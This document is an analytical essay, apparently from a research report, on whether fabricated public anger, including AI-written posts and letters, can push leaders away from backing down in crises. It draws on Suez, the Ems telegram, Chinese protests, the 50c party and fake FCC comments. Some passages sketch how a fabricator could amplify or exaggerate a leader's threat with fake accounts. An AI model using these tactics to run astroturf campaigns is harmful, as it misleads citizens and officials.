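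Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal that July. On 29 October, Israel invaded Egypt under a secret agreement with Britain and France. The next day, Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel twelve hours to withdraw from the canal and demanded to station their own troops along it. Egypt refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields and a small force landed, but the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars, and on 6 November Britain and France accepted a ceasefire.

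Britons do not seem to have punished their prime minister, Anthony Eden, for breaking his ultimatum in the 1956 Suez crisis. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 percent approved of his handling of the crisis. In December, 53 percent thought Britain had been right to stop the operation, and 34 percent thought it should have continued. Before the crisis peaked, more people had opposed an ultimatum than supported one. Eden's critics attacked him for getting Britain involved and for lying to parliament about the agreement with Israel. He resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, although some hawkish Conservatives may have encouraged him to go, and his party won a larger majority in 1959.

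Suez is a slightly awkward test because Britain did use force. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain thought the brief landing fulfilled the ultimatum, and that in Tomz's experiments a half-hearted use of force increased the penalty. The Labour opposition had also objected to the threat from the day Eden made it, which fits a public with strong views on policy better than one waiting to see whether he kept his word.

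The Iranian hostage crisis is their example of a president whom the public punished for a reason other than backing down. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Jimmy Carter's overall approval rating rose from 32 percent to 61 percent. In December, 76 percent approved of how he was handling the crisis. By January, 58 percent wanted stronger action, and on 8 April, 51 percent supported a military strike if Iran put the hostages on trial. On 17 April, Carter publicly threatened military action for the first time, to be taken if new sanctions failed. A rescue attempt failed a week later, and by June, 74 percent rated his handling of the crisis negatively.

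Most of the shift towards a harder line had therefore happened before Carter had made a clear threat that he could break. That shift was hawkish pressure, and Snyder and Borghard argue that it helped push him into the threat. They found no direct complaints that he had failed to act on his words. But pollsters never asked about this, so polls may have missed people who held it against him. Even the damage from the crisis as a whole is hard to isolate. Only 8 percent of voters in the 1980 election said the hostages were the main reason for their choice.

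Statistical studies of many crises have not resolved the disagreement. Snyder and Borghard cite a review by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, who found that the standard databases consist largely of disputes in which no leader made a relevant threat. Counts based on these databases can therefore reveal little about what happens when a leader backs down from a threat. Trager and Vavreck mention a finding by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans that democratic leaders who win a concession in a crisis do not stay in office longer than those who fight or stay out. The effect of a foreign success or failure that shifts approval by 20 points in a survey may have largely faded by the next election.

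The experimenters reply that the theory predicts few leaders will be ruined by backing down. Snyder and Borghard think this reply goes too far, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and anyone can observe what follows. They also doubt that experiments reproduce real life, because a scenario a few sentences long draws the reader's attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage may not.

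The two sides' evidence is partly compatible. In the experiments, many people disapprove of an empty threat once they have noticed it, but in the historical cases people often fail to notice, or care more about something else. Some more recent leaders may be exceptions. In 2012, Obama called the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". When the Syrian government used them a year later, he settled for a diplomatic solution, and he later told a journalist that backing down had hurt him politically. His remark is good evidence that he perceived an audience cost, but weaker evidence of how much support he lost among voters.

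### What could a fake crowd add?

A fabricator who wanted to increase the actual penalty for backing down would do best to start with a threat the leader really made. Fake accounts could keep reposting a genuine recording of the prime minister's ultimatum, so that citizens who would otherwise have forgotten it remembered it when she backed down. This would bring actual conditions closer to those in the experiments, and only the identities of the posters would be false. The tactic would have more effect in a country with weak news media, because fewer people there would already have heard about the broken threat.

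The fabricator could also exaggerate what the prime minister had said. In the 2006 experiment, respondents punished a leader 9 points more for breaking an explicit threat than for breaking a vague one. If the prime minister had said only that she would not tolerate the occupation, a campaign might insist that she had promised to send troops. Journalists could check that claim against her speech in minutes, but busy voters might not check it.

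The more explicit the threat, the fewer real citizens are left to turn against a leader who backs down. After the explicit threat in 2006, only 16 percent still approved of the president, so even a perfect campaign could have turned at most that 16 percent against the retreat. The penalty a leader imagines has no such limit. The politically active citizens in Tomz's study are also probably more likely than others to write to politicians and post about a crisis. A leader who judged the country by its most vocal members would then overestimate the audience cost even without fakes, and bots that imitated those people would look quite normal.

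None of these experiments showed respondents a crowd of angry fellow citizens, so we cannot tell from them whether such a crowd would have made people harsher. The closest evidence comes from Trager and Vavreck, who told some respondents in both of their surveys that the opposition party in Congress supported the president's decision, and told others that it sharply criticised the decision. Overall, this made no significant difference to approval. One line of criticism from strangers would probably have no more effect than one line from real politicians, but the surveys did not test a week of constant criticism on people's screens, which would be a very different treatment.

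## What happened in past crises when public anger was stirred up or staged?

People in a survey experiment read about a retreat alone, whereas past crises show what can happen when there is an angry crowd and a government has helped stir it up. In some crises, a government inflamed a rival's public, as Prussia did to France in 1870. In others, a government managed its own nationalists, as China has done often enough since 1999 for scholars to compare the crises. Most of the anger in these cases seems to have been real, even where officials had encouraged it, so the cases are mainly evidence about the second route to a leader's decision, in which real people come to demand a harder line.

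### The Ems telegram

In the summer of 1870, Spain offered its throne to Prince Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia. France did not want a Prussian ally to its south as well as Prussia to its east. On 6 July, the French foreign minister, the Duke of Gramont, warned in parliament that France would not allow it. Leopold's family then withdrew his candidacy, as France had wanted, but Gramont told his ambassador, Count Benedetti, to get a promise from Wilhelm that he would never agree to such a candidacy again.

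Benedetti put this to the king on 13 July at the spa town of Ems. Heinrich Abeken, one of the king's officials, telegraphed an account to the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, in Berlin. Bismarck's *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch* prints the telegram beside the version he gave to the newspapers. In Abeken's telegram, the king says Benedetti intercepted him on the promenade and pressed him for the promise. The king refused, "somewhat severely" by the end, because nobody could bind himself for all time. He added that he himself had not yet heard from Leopold's family. When he heard from them later that day, he decided not to see Benedetti again and sent an adjutant to tell him that the news of the withdrawal was now confirmed and that the king had nothing further to say. The king let Bismarck decide whether to publish the demand and its rejection.

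Bismarck cut the conversation on the promenade, the king's reasons for refusing, and the message that confirmation had arrived from the text he published. The king originally declined another meeting with the ambassador after passing on the news they were both waiting for, but in the published version the ambassador makes a demand and the king refuses to see him again.

Bismarck did not quite limit himself to striking out words, "without adding or altering anything", as he insisted in his *Memoirs* (1906). His version opens with a new statement that Spain had already officially informed France of the withdrawal, which makes Benedetti's demand look like an attempt to pick a quarrel. According to the commentary in Abeken and Bismarck's *Ems Dispatch, Bismarck's Edited Version*, Germans saw an unacceptable French ultimatum in the edited text, while the French saw a king rudely rejecting a sincere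 effort to settle the dispute.

Bismarck attributed the effect to the telegram's form. Abeken's account would have looked like part of a continuing negotiation, whereas the short version looked final. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, who was dining with him, remarked that a parley had become "a flourish in answer to a challenge". Bismarck told his guests that he would send the text to the newspapers and every Prussian embassy so that Paris would have it before midnight, and that it would act as "a red rag upon the Gallic bull". Unusually, he wanted to be attacked, because he thought success depended on who appeared to have started the war.

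The French news agency Havas made things worse in Paris by leaving the word *Adjutant* untranslated. In German it meant a senior aide to the king, but French readers took it for *adjudant*, a non-commissioned officer, and thought Wilhelm had sent someone of that rank to dismiss their ambassador. Crowds called for a march on Berlin. On 14 July, the French ministers decided to mobilise, then wavered and discussed asking for a congress of the European powers, but dropped the idea that night. France declared war on 19 July, and the south German states sided with Prussia.

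If the outrage over the telegram mattered, it was probably because the French decision was already finely balanced. Gramont had publicly threatened war a week before anyone edited the telegram, and he had made a further demand after getting his way, so the government was already ready to risk a war. Historians therefore generally treat the telegram as the trigger for a war that had deeper causes. Bismarck's own account also deserves some suspicion, since he wrote it some twenty years later and enjoyed taking credit for the result. But the wavering on 14 July suggests that some ministers still wanted a way out, and a congress would have been hard to defend to people who believed that Prussia had just insulted France.

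In the Ems Dispatch, Bismarck provoked real public anger by shortening a true account, without faking any opinions. The nearest modern equivalent would be a genuine recording of a diplomat with two sentences removed, which would not need bots to spread.

Popular histories give a similar role to the American "yellow press", the sensational newspapers that demanded action against Spain before the war of 1898. Historians doubt that these papers caused the war. In Media Myth Alert (2011), the historian W. Joseph Campbell points out that President William McKinley's administration dismissed them as a nuisance and did not treat them as a guide to what Americans thought.

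### Why would a government let its own crowds gather?

An authoritarian government in a dispute has trouble proving that its people will not let it compromise, because they cannot vote it out. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that street protests against a foreign country can solve this problem. A government that allows such protests risks instability, because the crowd may turn on its own rulers. It also makes backing down harder, because breaking up a patriotic march would make it look unpatriotic. Foreigners who can see this have more reason to make concessions.

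Stopping a protest sends the opposite signal. ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, a summary of Weiss's later book of that name, explains that a government that represses nationalists shows it is willing to spend political capital at home for cooperation abroad. The government also keeps more room to back down.

Weiss tested this on two crises between China and the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said the bombing was a mistake, but many people in China did not believe it. The Chinese authorities let students march on the American embassy in Beijing and provided buses to take them there. Protesters threw stones at the building, and the ambassador was stuck inside for several days. President Bill Clinton apologised in public, and the United States later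 paid compensation.

In April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. This time Chinese authorities kept students from marching. They held the 24 crew members for eleven days and released them after the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death. Weiss argues that the way China handled protest in the two crises affected what American officials believed about its resolve.

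But the crises differed in other ways. In 1999, the United States had bombed an embassy and could hardly dispute who was at fault. In 2001, each government blamed the other, and China was holding people whom the United States wanted back. Clinton might well have apologised in 1999 even if no one had protested in Beijing. The two cases show that officials paid attention to the crowds, but they are too few to measure how much the crowds changed the outcome.

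In 2012, China treated its nationalists differently in two island disputes. In May, a month into a standoff with the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal, threatening state editorials set off a wave of online calls for war, according to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*. But the police intervened when people tried to demonstrate in person, according to Weiss (2016) in *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*. The Philippines returned to negotiations, and China soon controlled the shoal. China had got its way while permitting only the safer, online form of anger, although its ships may have influenced the Philippines more than the online anger did. The success was also incomplete, because the Philippines later took China to an international tribunal and won.

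The other dispute was with Japan, over the islands that Japan calls the Senkaku and China the Diaoyu. In September, the Japanese government bought three of them from their private owner. State propaganda and looser censorship then helped bring crowds into the streets of dozens of Chinese cities, and some protesters turned violent. Chinese government patrol boats began entering the waters around the islands. Japan chose not to confront them and has tolerated their regular presence since. Asia Society thinks the protests may have helped convince Japanese leaders that resisting would be too risky.

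But large protests in August had failed to stop the purchase. Tokyo's nationalist governor, Shintaro Ishihara, was raising money to buy the islands himself, and Japan's prime minister, Yoshihiko Noda, went ahead partly to prevent that. Chinese anger could make the purchase more dangerous abroad, but it could not make it easier for Noda to back down at home.

### How do Chinese citizens judge tough talk?

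Weiss's argument depends on Chinese citizens holding a retreat against their government. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) tested what citizens hold against it. They ran two national survey experiments among Chinese internet users between October 2015 and March 2016. One described a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded only some respondents of real events in China's territorial disputes. Both experiments measured respondents' approval of the government's performance.

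Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force. This is close to an audience cost, and it matches what researchers have found among Americans. Surprisingly, the Chinese respondents approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that turn out to be empty, whereas the Americans in Trager and Vavreck's survey had punished even a vague threat.

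If these answers are honest, a Chinese leader can talk tough without losing much room to back down, as long as he commits to nothing specific. He could satisfy an angry crowd this way, real or fake. A campaign would be dangerous if it pushed him into a specific promise. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success, and when respondents read about China's humiliation by foreign powers between the 1840s and the 1940s.

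Weiss and Dafoe also found that foreign actions could reduce support for the Chinese government even when it had made no new threat. Disapproval rose when they reminded respondents that American B-52 bombers had flown through an air zone China had declared over the East China Sea, and that American planes had ignored Chinese warnings about surveillance flights. The surveys happened to be running when American warships patrolled the South China Sea on 27 October 2015 and 30 January 2016, and approval of the government dipped after each patrol.

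These dips are rare evidence of a public reacting to a real confrontation as it happened. They do not show the effect of the patrols alone, though, because people also saw Chinese state media's coverage. Washington regarded the patrols as routine and legal, but the state media denounced them as provocations. So the government may have lost approval partly because its own media had stirred up hawkish anger.

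### What were China's fake posts for?

Chinese officials have also written social media posts that appear to come from ordinary people. People in China call the writers the "50c party", after a rumour that the government pays them 50 cents (half a yuan) per post. Journalists and academics long believed that these writers argued with the government's critics and with foreigners. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, were the first to test this belief systematically, and found it mostly wrong.

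In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published the emails of the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in the south-eastern province of Jiangxi. Workers had written to the office to claim credit for posts they had completed. King and colleagues went through 2,341 emails from 2013 and 2014 and extracted 43,757 posts that they knew to be fabricated. They used these posts to learn what such writing looks like and who produces it, and extended the analysis in stages to the rest of China. To check their predictions, they surveyed people they had identified as likely members of the 50c party.

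King and colleagues estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million posts a year, or more than 1.2 million a day. Almost none of these posts argued with anyone. Most were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, thanks and praise for the heroes of the revolution. The posts also came in coordinated bursts. *Chinese government wields fake social media posts against collective action, study finds* (Powell, 2016) describes these bursts as an attempt to appear "viral". King and colleagues concluded that the aim was to change the subject whenever people were discussing something that might lead them to protest.

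A government with this aim would have little use for fabricated demands for war, because nationalist anger can also bring people into the streets. The largest documented programme of fabricated opinion before generative AI therefore seems to have been built mainly to calm the public. The evidence comes from one district office over two years, however, and a national agency might give different orders in a military crisis. The figure of 448 million also depends on how well Zhanggong represents the country. Still, the study shows that a state can fabricate opinion on a vast scale by hand, so AI does more to lower the cost of this work and let more groups afford it than to expand what Beijing can do.

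King and colleagues also classified 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party. Twenty-nine percent of the posts taunted foreign countries, 36 percent argued about controversial matters, and only 5 percent were cheerleading. The accused wrote quite differently from the people in the leaked emails. The few whom the researchers could identify included a comedian, a lawyer and a well-known nationalist blogger, and none seemed likely to be working for the government. Some nationalists do defend China online without pay, and other users call them the "volunteer" 50c party.

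A foreign diplomat who assumes that an official wrote a furious Chinese post about Japan is therefore probably wrong. Censors may have chosen to leave the post up, but the anger likely belongs to a real person, who could be just as angry about a retreat.

### Do foreigners believe the crowd?

In theory, foreigners should find a crowd less persuasive if the government could have staged it. Asia Society's experiment comes closest to testing this. In the summer of 2022, researchers surveyed 10,852 people in eleven countries, including Japan, India, Vietnam, Australia and Taiwan. Respondents first read about an accidental clash with China, at sea or on a land border. Both governments were keeping it secret while China made private threats. Respondents estimated how likely China was to use force, impose economic punishment and back down. Then they learned that the Chinese government had made the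 crisis public. Some read that it had issued a threatening statement, some that Chinese internet users were calling for war, and some that mass protests had broken out in China. All respondents then repeated their estimates.

Forty-three percent raised their estimate of China's resolve and 39 percent lowered it. Many people who suspected the crowd was staged took it as evidence of weakness, rather than ignoring it as a simple theory of discounting predicts. This can be reasonable if a government that meant to fight would rather prepare quietly, since a noisy one is then more likely to be bluffing. Respondents in Australia, New Zealand and South Korea seemed to think street protests made an attack less likely by letting people release their anger.

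The details partly support Weiss's theory. People generally took street protests as a sign that China would not back down, as she would expect. But of the three kinds of news, protests did the least to convince them that China would escalate. Official statements also did poorly, and many respondents read them as a bluff. Online anger was more convincing than official statements about military force, even though it is far easier to fake than a march.

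Vietnam was the exception. Respondents there clearly lowered their estimates of China's willingness to use force after reading about online calls for war, but they took street protests more seriously. Asia Society suggests that people who also live under a communist party know how such a party can manipulate the internet. If so, people who are familiar with fabrication do discount it and put more trust in signals that are harder to produce.

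The experiment has two weaknesses as a test. It surveyed ordinary citizens, but in a crisis the people judging a foreign crowd are officials with embassies and intelligence reports. Every respondent also learned that the Chinese government had publicised the crisis, so there was no comparison group in which the secret came out by itself. Some of the changes may reflect the publicity, or people answering the same questions twice.

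When asked about policy, between 60 and 65 percent of respondents kept the same view of what their own country should do. Nearly 20 percent became more favourable to sending military reinforcements, and 17 percent became less so. This small net shift runs against China's interests and was clearer in some places, including Taiwan and Australia. In Japan and the Philippines, people moved somewhat towards compromise. Another danger is that when a crowd in one country does provoke people in another, it can shrink both leaders' room to back down. This might happen even if the first crowd was fake, since people abroad can be provoked without checking whether the anger is real.

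### Does cheap fabrication weaken the signal further?

AI should do little direct damage to the signal that Weiss describes, because a thousand AI-run accounts do not endanger a government the way a street protest does. Foreign governments also have ways to verify a march that do not work for a hashtag. In 1999, for example, diplomats in Beijing could see the crowd from their windows.

Online anger has more credibility to lose. Respondents in 2022 still gave it some weight, but they answered before ChatGPT made fluent machine writing familiar to the public. If people elsewhere come to treat online anger as the Vietnamese respondents did, a government whose internet users are truly furious will find it harder to prove that the anger is real. King and colleagues' work on false accusations suggests that observers already mistake real nationalists for paid propagandists. An opponent who makes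 this mistake may press a leader who cannot safely back down.

If nobody believes that a government's angry internet users are genuine, it can let them protest in the streets, where foreigners will take them more seriously. But street protests are persuasive because they are dangerous to the government, so it would have to accept that danger. If online anger is easy to fake, governments could therefore be pushed towards riskier ways of showing that they are under pressure. This is an inference from Weiss's theory, and the cases from 1999 to 2012 cannot confirm it because online anger was harder to fake then.

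### Can a government turn the anger off?

Beijing has repeatedly stopped or prevented street protests. It ended the protests of 1999 within days and prevented any in 2001. After the anniversary of the Japanese invasion of Manchuria on 18 September 2012, police told people to stop demonstrating against Japan, and the marches ended. Weiss adds that the authorities suppressed anti-Vietnamese demonstrations in 2014, after rioters in Vietnam had killed several Chinese workers. When the tribunal ruled for the Philippines in July 2016, censors restrained the most extreme calls for war and police reportedly stood guard outside the Philippine embassy. No protests had taken place two days after the ruling, but in the following days nationalists protested outside branches of the American restaurant chain KFC in several Chinese cities.

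Even with that exception, the record poses a problem for the theory of protest as a signal. If the government can usually end a protest when it likes, then allowing one commits it to very little, and foreigners would be right to discount it. One possible answer is that a protest may be harder to end once it has grown. Police can turn back a few dozen students at a campus gate much more easily than they can clear a full square. The government also chooses which protests to suppress, and presumably picks those it expects to suppress easily, so its successes are weak evidence that it could have ended the others.

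In *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014), an interview in The Diplomat, Weiss disputed the common belief that China's Communist Party can use or drop nationalism at will. Ending street protests does not change what people think. In her surveys with Dafoe, roughly 60 percent of respondents expected international arbitration of China's territorial disputes to give China a total or partial victory. People who expect this are likely to be disappointed by almost any compromise, even if no one is protesting.

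A government has even less control over the anger it causes abroad. Asia Society reports that the violence of 2012 did lasting harm to Japanese views of China. China's campaign against South Korea over an American missile defence system, which began in 2016, provoked a conservative backlash in South Korea and at first made its government more committed to the system. After soldiers died in clashes on the Indian border in 2020, Beijing instead tried to keep the Chinese public from learning much about the crisis. Preventing anger may be easier than calming it, but a government can prevent it this way only while it controls the news. A foreign group with a network of fake accounts could try to publicise a clash that the government wanted to keep quiet.

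None of these cases shows what would happen if Beijing encouraged its nationalists, then silenced them and gave up something important. In 2016, it tried to restrain them but conceded nothing, since it declared the tribunal's ruling void. In 2001, it gave back the crew, but it had kept people off the streets from the start and could present the American letter as an apology. The Chinese cases are therefore good evidence that a government can stop a demonstration, but much weaker evidence that it can avoid the political penalty for a retreat.

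## How do leaders judge public opinion, and can fake messages mislead them?

Even if police clear protesters from a square, the government still has to guess how many people at home would resent a retreat. As the deadline for the island approaches, the prime minister can consult polls, the press, constituents' messages, social media and her party colleagues. These sources differ in how quickly they provide information and how easily an outsider could tamper with them.

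### What reaches the prime minister, and when

A good poll is the best way to check whether the loudest voices represent the public, but it takes days. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the Israel Democracy Institute (2025) surveyed a representative sample of Israelis from 15 to 17 June. It found that 82 percent of Jewish Israelis supported the attack and its timing, while 65 percent of Arab Israelis opposed both. Even this quick survey did not begin until the third day of the war. A government can commission a rougher poll overnight, but even that may be too slow in a crisis like Suez, where the British and French ultimatum allowed only twelve hours.

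Even a genuine poll can exaggerate public support for war. Americans and Israelis support military action much more strongly when they are asked a plain yes-or-no question than when they can choose diplomacy instead. Offering that choice can turn a majority for force into a majority for diplomacy.

Press coverage appears within hours, and politicians often react to it in advance. Heaton, writing for the University of East Anglia, describes the "Daily Mail test", in which British members of parliament imagine how a tabloid would present a policy before they decide on it. He reports research suggesting that politicians' assumptions about the media's influence affect British foreign policy more than the coverage does. A fabricator could exploit this habit just by making hostile coverage easier for politicians to imagine.

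Party colleagues can telephone a prime minister within minutes. The British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, calls members of parliament "a conduit between the public and government" in *Government Foreign Policy Must Reckon with an Increasingly Muscular Parliament*. They also vote in parliament, so their anger matters even when the country doesn't share it. An outsider would struggle to impersonate a colleague whose voice the prime minister knows, but could easily send that colleague fake messages, and the prime minister would then hear the fake opinion from someone she trusts.

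Emails from constituents and social media posts arrive almost at once. A leader rarely reads many of them and relies on aides to count them and pick out examples. A British member of parliament represents roughly 75,000 voters, so 300 furious emails would come from only 0.4 percent of them, even if every sender were real. Monitoring software has a similar weakness because it can count posts and accounts more easily than the people behind them. In the first hours of a crisis, a prime minister may have little to go on besides these messages, her colleagues and her own instincts.

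### Do decision-makers act on what they hear?

In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) tested whether public opinion affected how willing current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, were to use force. In the scenario, given in the article's supplementary information, ten armed men planning to take hostages come out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border, and some escape back into Lebanon. The government is considering an attack on their bases, and its security advisers disagree. Some members read that more than 75 percent of voters wanted the attack, and others read that more than 75 percent opposed it. Members who read that the public supported the attack were more willing to use force.

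They also believed that a government would suffer heavily for defying the public. They were asked what would happen if a government went to war against the public's wishes, and if it stayed out of a war the public wanted. Only the second question concerns hawkish pressure, and neither mentions a threat, so the answers are not estimates of an audience cost.

The experiment cannot show whether fabricating angry letters alone would have this effect, because the polls, demonstrations and letters in each version all agreed. It also had no group that read nothing about public opinion, so the difference could come from opposition discouraging members as much as from support encouraging them. Of the 288 people the researchers could contact, 87 answered. Of those, 76 percent had left the Knesset and no longer had to face voters, although 43 percent had served as ministers or deputy ministers.

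In *Does Public Opinion Affect the Preferences of Foreign Policy Leaders?* (2022), Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia showed some sitting British members of parliament real poll results about Britain's military role in the South China Sea. These members' own preferences moved towards the public's, though the subject was less urgent than an armed raid.

Public opinion can also affect decisions about nuclear weapons. Herzog (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British officials. High public support made them notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. Public support mattered less when the other side had already used a nuclear weapon. It also strongly affected how credible they found another country's nuclear threats. An official who mistook fabricated public support in a foreign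 country for real support might therefore take that country's threat more seriously.

Advisers who never face an election also respond to public opinion. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, found that American military officers were less likely to recommend force when the public opposed it. This finding doesn't establish that officers are more likely to recommend war when the public calls for it. But it does mean that fake posts could influence a leader who never saw them, by misleading her advisers about public opinion.

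All four experiments concern the last steps of the first route, where a leader's estimate of public opinion changes and alters the decision. Respondents had little reason to doubt what they read about the public, because a researcher had told them. A prime minister reading messages on her phone must first judge whether they come from real members of the public.

### How far do politicians misjudge the public?

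Politicians could easily dismiss a few thousand fake messages if they already knew what their voters thought. The best-known evidence that they do not is in Broockman and Skovron's *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018). They collected 3,765 surveys from American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014, asking what share of their constituents supported various policies. They compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion in each district, based on a large national survey.

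Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were. The error was largest on gun control, where it exceeded 20 percentage points. In an earlier brief, *What Politicians Believe About Their Constituents*, Broockman and Skovron estimated that state legislators were typically off by 15 points. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats. Even in districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one.

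The politicians' estimates rose and fell with real opinion from district to district, but they were too conservative almost everywhere. A leader who made the same kind of error might know that the capital is less hawkish than the border provinces and still misjudge whether most of the country would accept a retreat.

Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative set of people. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House of Representatives. Some activists also tried to make their side look larger than it was. A 2009 strategy memo from one conservative group recommended filling politicians' public meetings so that they would "be made to feel that a majority" opposed President Barack Obama's programme. This plan relied on real citizens with real opinions, but a troll farm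 could use the same tactic without recruiting any.

Later research has cast doubt on this explanation. Pilet and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found the same conservative bias in a majority of them. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, argue that a bias found in such different political systems is unlikely to have a simple cause like who writes to politicians. They add that research since 2018 has not supported the contact explanation.

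Part of the error may come from how researchers ask. Dias and colleagues had 788 Canadian municipal politicians estimate where their average constituent stood between left and right, and also draw how all their constituents were spread across that range. The average of the drawings was much closer to the truth than the single estimate, and the conservative bias fell by half. Politicians seem to know more about their constituents than they convey in a single estimate. A prime minister who asks her staff for one figure on "the public mood" may get a worse answer than one who asks which groups would object to a retreat and how large they are.

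The drawings also showed that politicians thought first of constituents whose politics resembled their own. In the Niskanen Center interview *Elites Misperceive the Public*, the political scientist Alex Furnas says that American political elites similarly overestimated public support for policies they strongly favoured, by about 12 points. A hawkish minister may therefore accept fake hawkish messages as real because they match what he already thinks the public wants.

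None of this shows that politicians overestimate how warlike the public is. The American surveys covered issues such as guns, marriage and health insurance, and the Canadian one covered general ideology. On foreign policy, American officials and experts have tended to make a different mistake, overestimating how isolationist the public is. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Bill Clinton's administration decided to withdraw from Somalia, although polls showed that Americans were more willing to continue than the White House assumed.

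Officials who share this stereotype would expect voters to welcome a retreat, and it might take a large number of fake posts demanding war to change their minds. But in countries where officials expect the public to be nationalist, such as China, the same posts would confirm what they already believed.

Whatever causes the general bias, individual messages can still matter. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll, changed how legislators voted. Legislators learned from these what people thought about a particular bill, on which they may have had little other information. A leader in a sudden crisis over an obscure island could have similarly little information about public opinion.

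### Did online support affect the fighting in Gaza?

In an experiment, the researcher chooses what politicians learn about public opinion. In *Does Social Media Influence Conflict?*, Thomas Zeitzoff (2018) instead examined whether the two sides in a real war, the November 2012 conflict between Israel and Hamas, responded to online support. For each of the conflict's 179 hours, he compared what each side did with the online support it was receiving from audiences around the world, measured by how often Twitter users posted the rival hashtags #GazaUnderAttack and #IsraelUnderFire. He also tracked the involvement of the United States, Egypt and the United Nations.

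Zeitzoff analysed the records with a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. The model estimates how Israel's conduct usually changes in the hours after online support for Hamas rises more than the preceding hours would predict. He found that such shifts reduced the intensity of the fighting, particularly on Israel's side. A sudden rise in support for Hamas cut the intensity of Israel's attacks by more than half, a larger effect than any of the three international actors had.

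The timing fits a government responding to opinion, and it rules out the simplest alternative, that attacks drove the online reaction and nothing happened in the other direction. But it does not prove that the online reaction changed Israel's behavior. A strike that kills a family may set off a wave of online sympathy within the hour and also lead a foreign minister to call the Israeli government. If the call persuades Israel to hold back, the online sympathy will appear to have caused the restraint. Zeitzoff's measures of outside involvement deal with some of this problem, but no hourly record includes every private call. Israel may also have slowed its attacks for military reasons, for instance because it had already hit the targets it had ready.

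Minutes of meetings in which Israeli ministers discussed the online reaction would help to settle whether they responded to it. Without such evidence, the study makes a response plausible but does not establish one. It also concerns foreign sympathisers rather than voters who might punish a retreat, and it suggests that online pressure restrained the stronger side. Online demands for more attacks might not have had an equal effect in the opposite direction.

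The study's measure may be its more useful feature for understanding fabricated opinion, because a count of hashtags includes posts from bots as well as people. If Israel's government was watching similar counts in 2012, a network of fake accounts could have changed the numbers it saw.

### Can fake letters pass for real ones?

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023). In 2020, they sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 American state legislators. Each appeared to come from a citizen arguing for or against a policy on one of six issues, including gun control and policing. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, then one of the most advanced language models, wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner reasoned that legislators would not answer an email they recognised as machine-written.

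On three of the six issues, legislators' response rates to AI-written and human-written letters were statistically indistinguishable. On the other three, legislators answered the AI-written letters less often, but only by about two percentage points on average. Models have improved a lot since 2020, so even that small difference may have disappeared.

A reply is weak evidence of persuasion, however, because an aide can send a polite answer without telling the legislator, and a legislator who reads the letter may not change his or her mind. The experiment shows that machine-written letters can get past the first reader, but not what would happen if a thousand arrived in one morning. That many letters might convince a legislator or make the staff suspicious.

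Public consultations have already faced floods of that size. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

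Fake comments came from both sides. A campaign funded by the broadband industry spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, or about 50 cents each. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters, but mostly attached people's names to comments without their consent. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names. The industry campaign also sent over half a million letters to Congress, so fabricated opinion reached elected politicians as well as a regulator.

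The fake comments probably did not change the decision. The commission's chairman, Ajit Pai, had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, and the commission approved it that December. According to the attorney general, the industry wanted to give him "cover" by making the repeal look popular. A prime minister who had already decided to fight might welcome fake public support for the same reason, and see little point in investigating it.

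A more recent case involves AI, though the evidence of fabrication is weaker. In June 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area rejected rules to gradually replace gas water heaters and furnaces with electric ones, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a consultant had organised the campaign using CiviClick, a company that sells AI software for contacting officials. When the regulator's staff wrote to some of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not sent the comments.

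Three denials are enough to show that something went wrong, but too few to show how often. Software might reword a message for a resident who agrees with it, or send one in the name of someone who has never heard of it. The regulator could count both as opposition, though in the second case the named person never expressed any. The reports also don't establish that the comments decided the vote, since the gas industry and many local politicians openly opposed the rules too.

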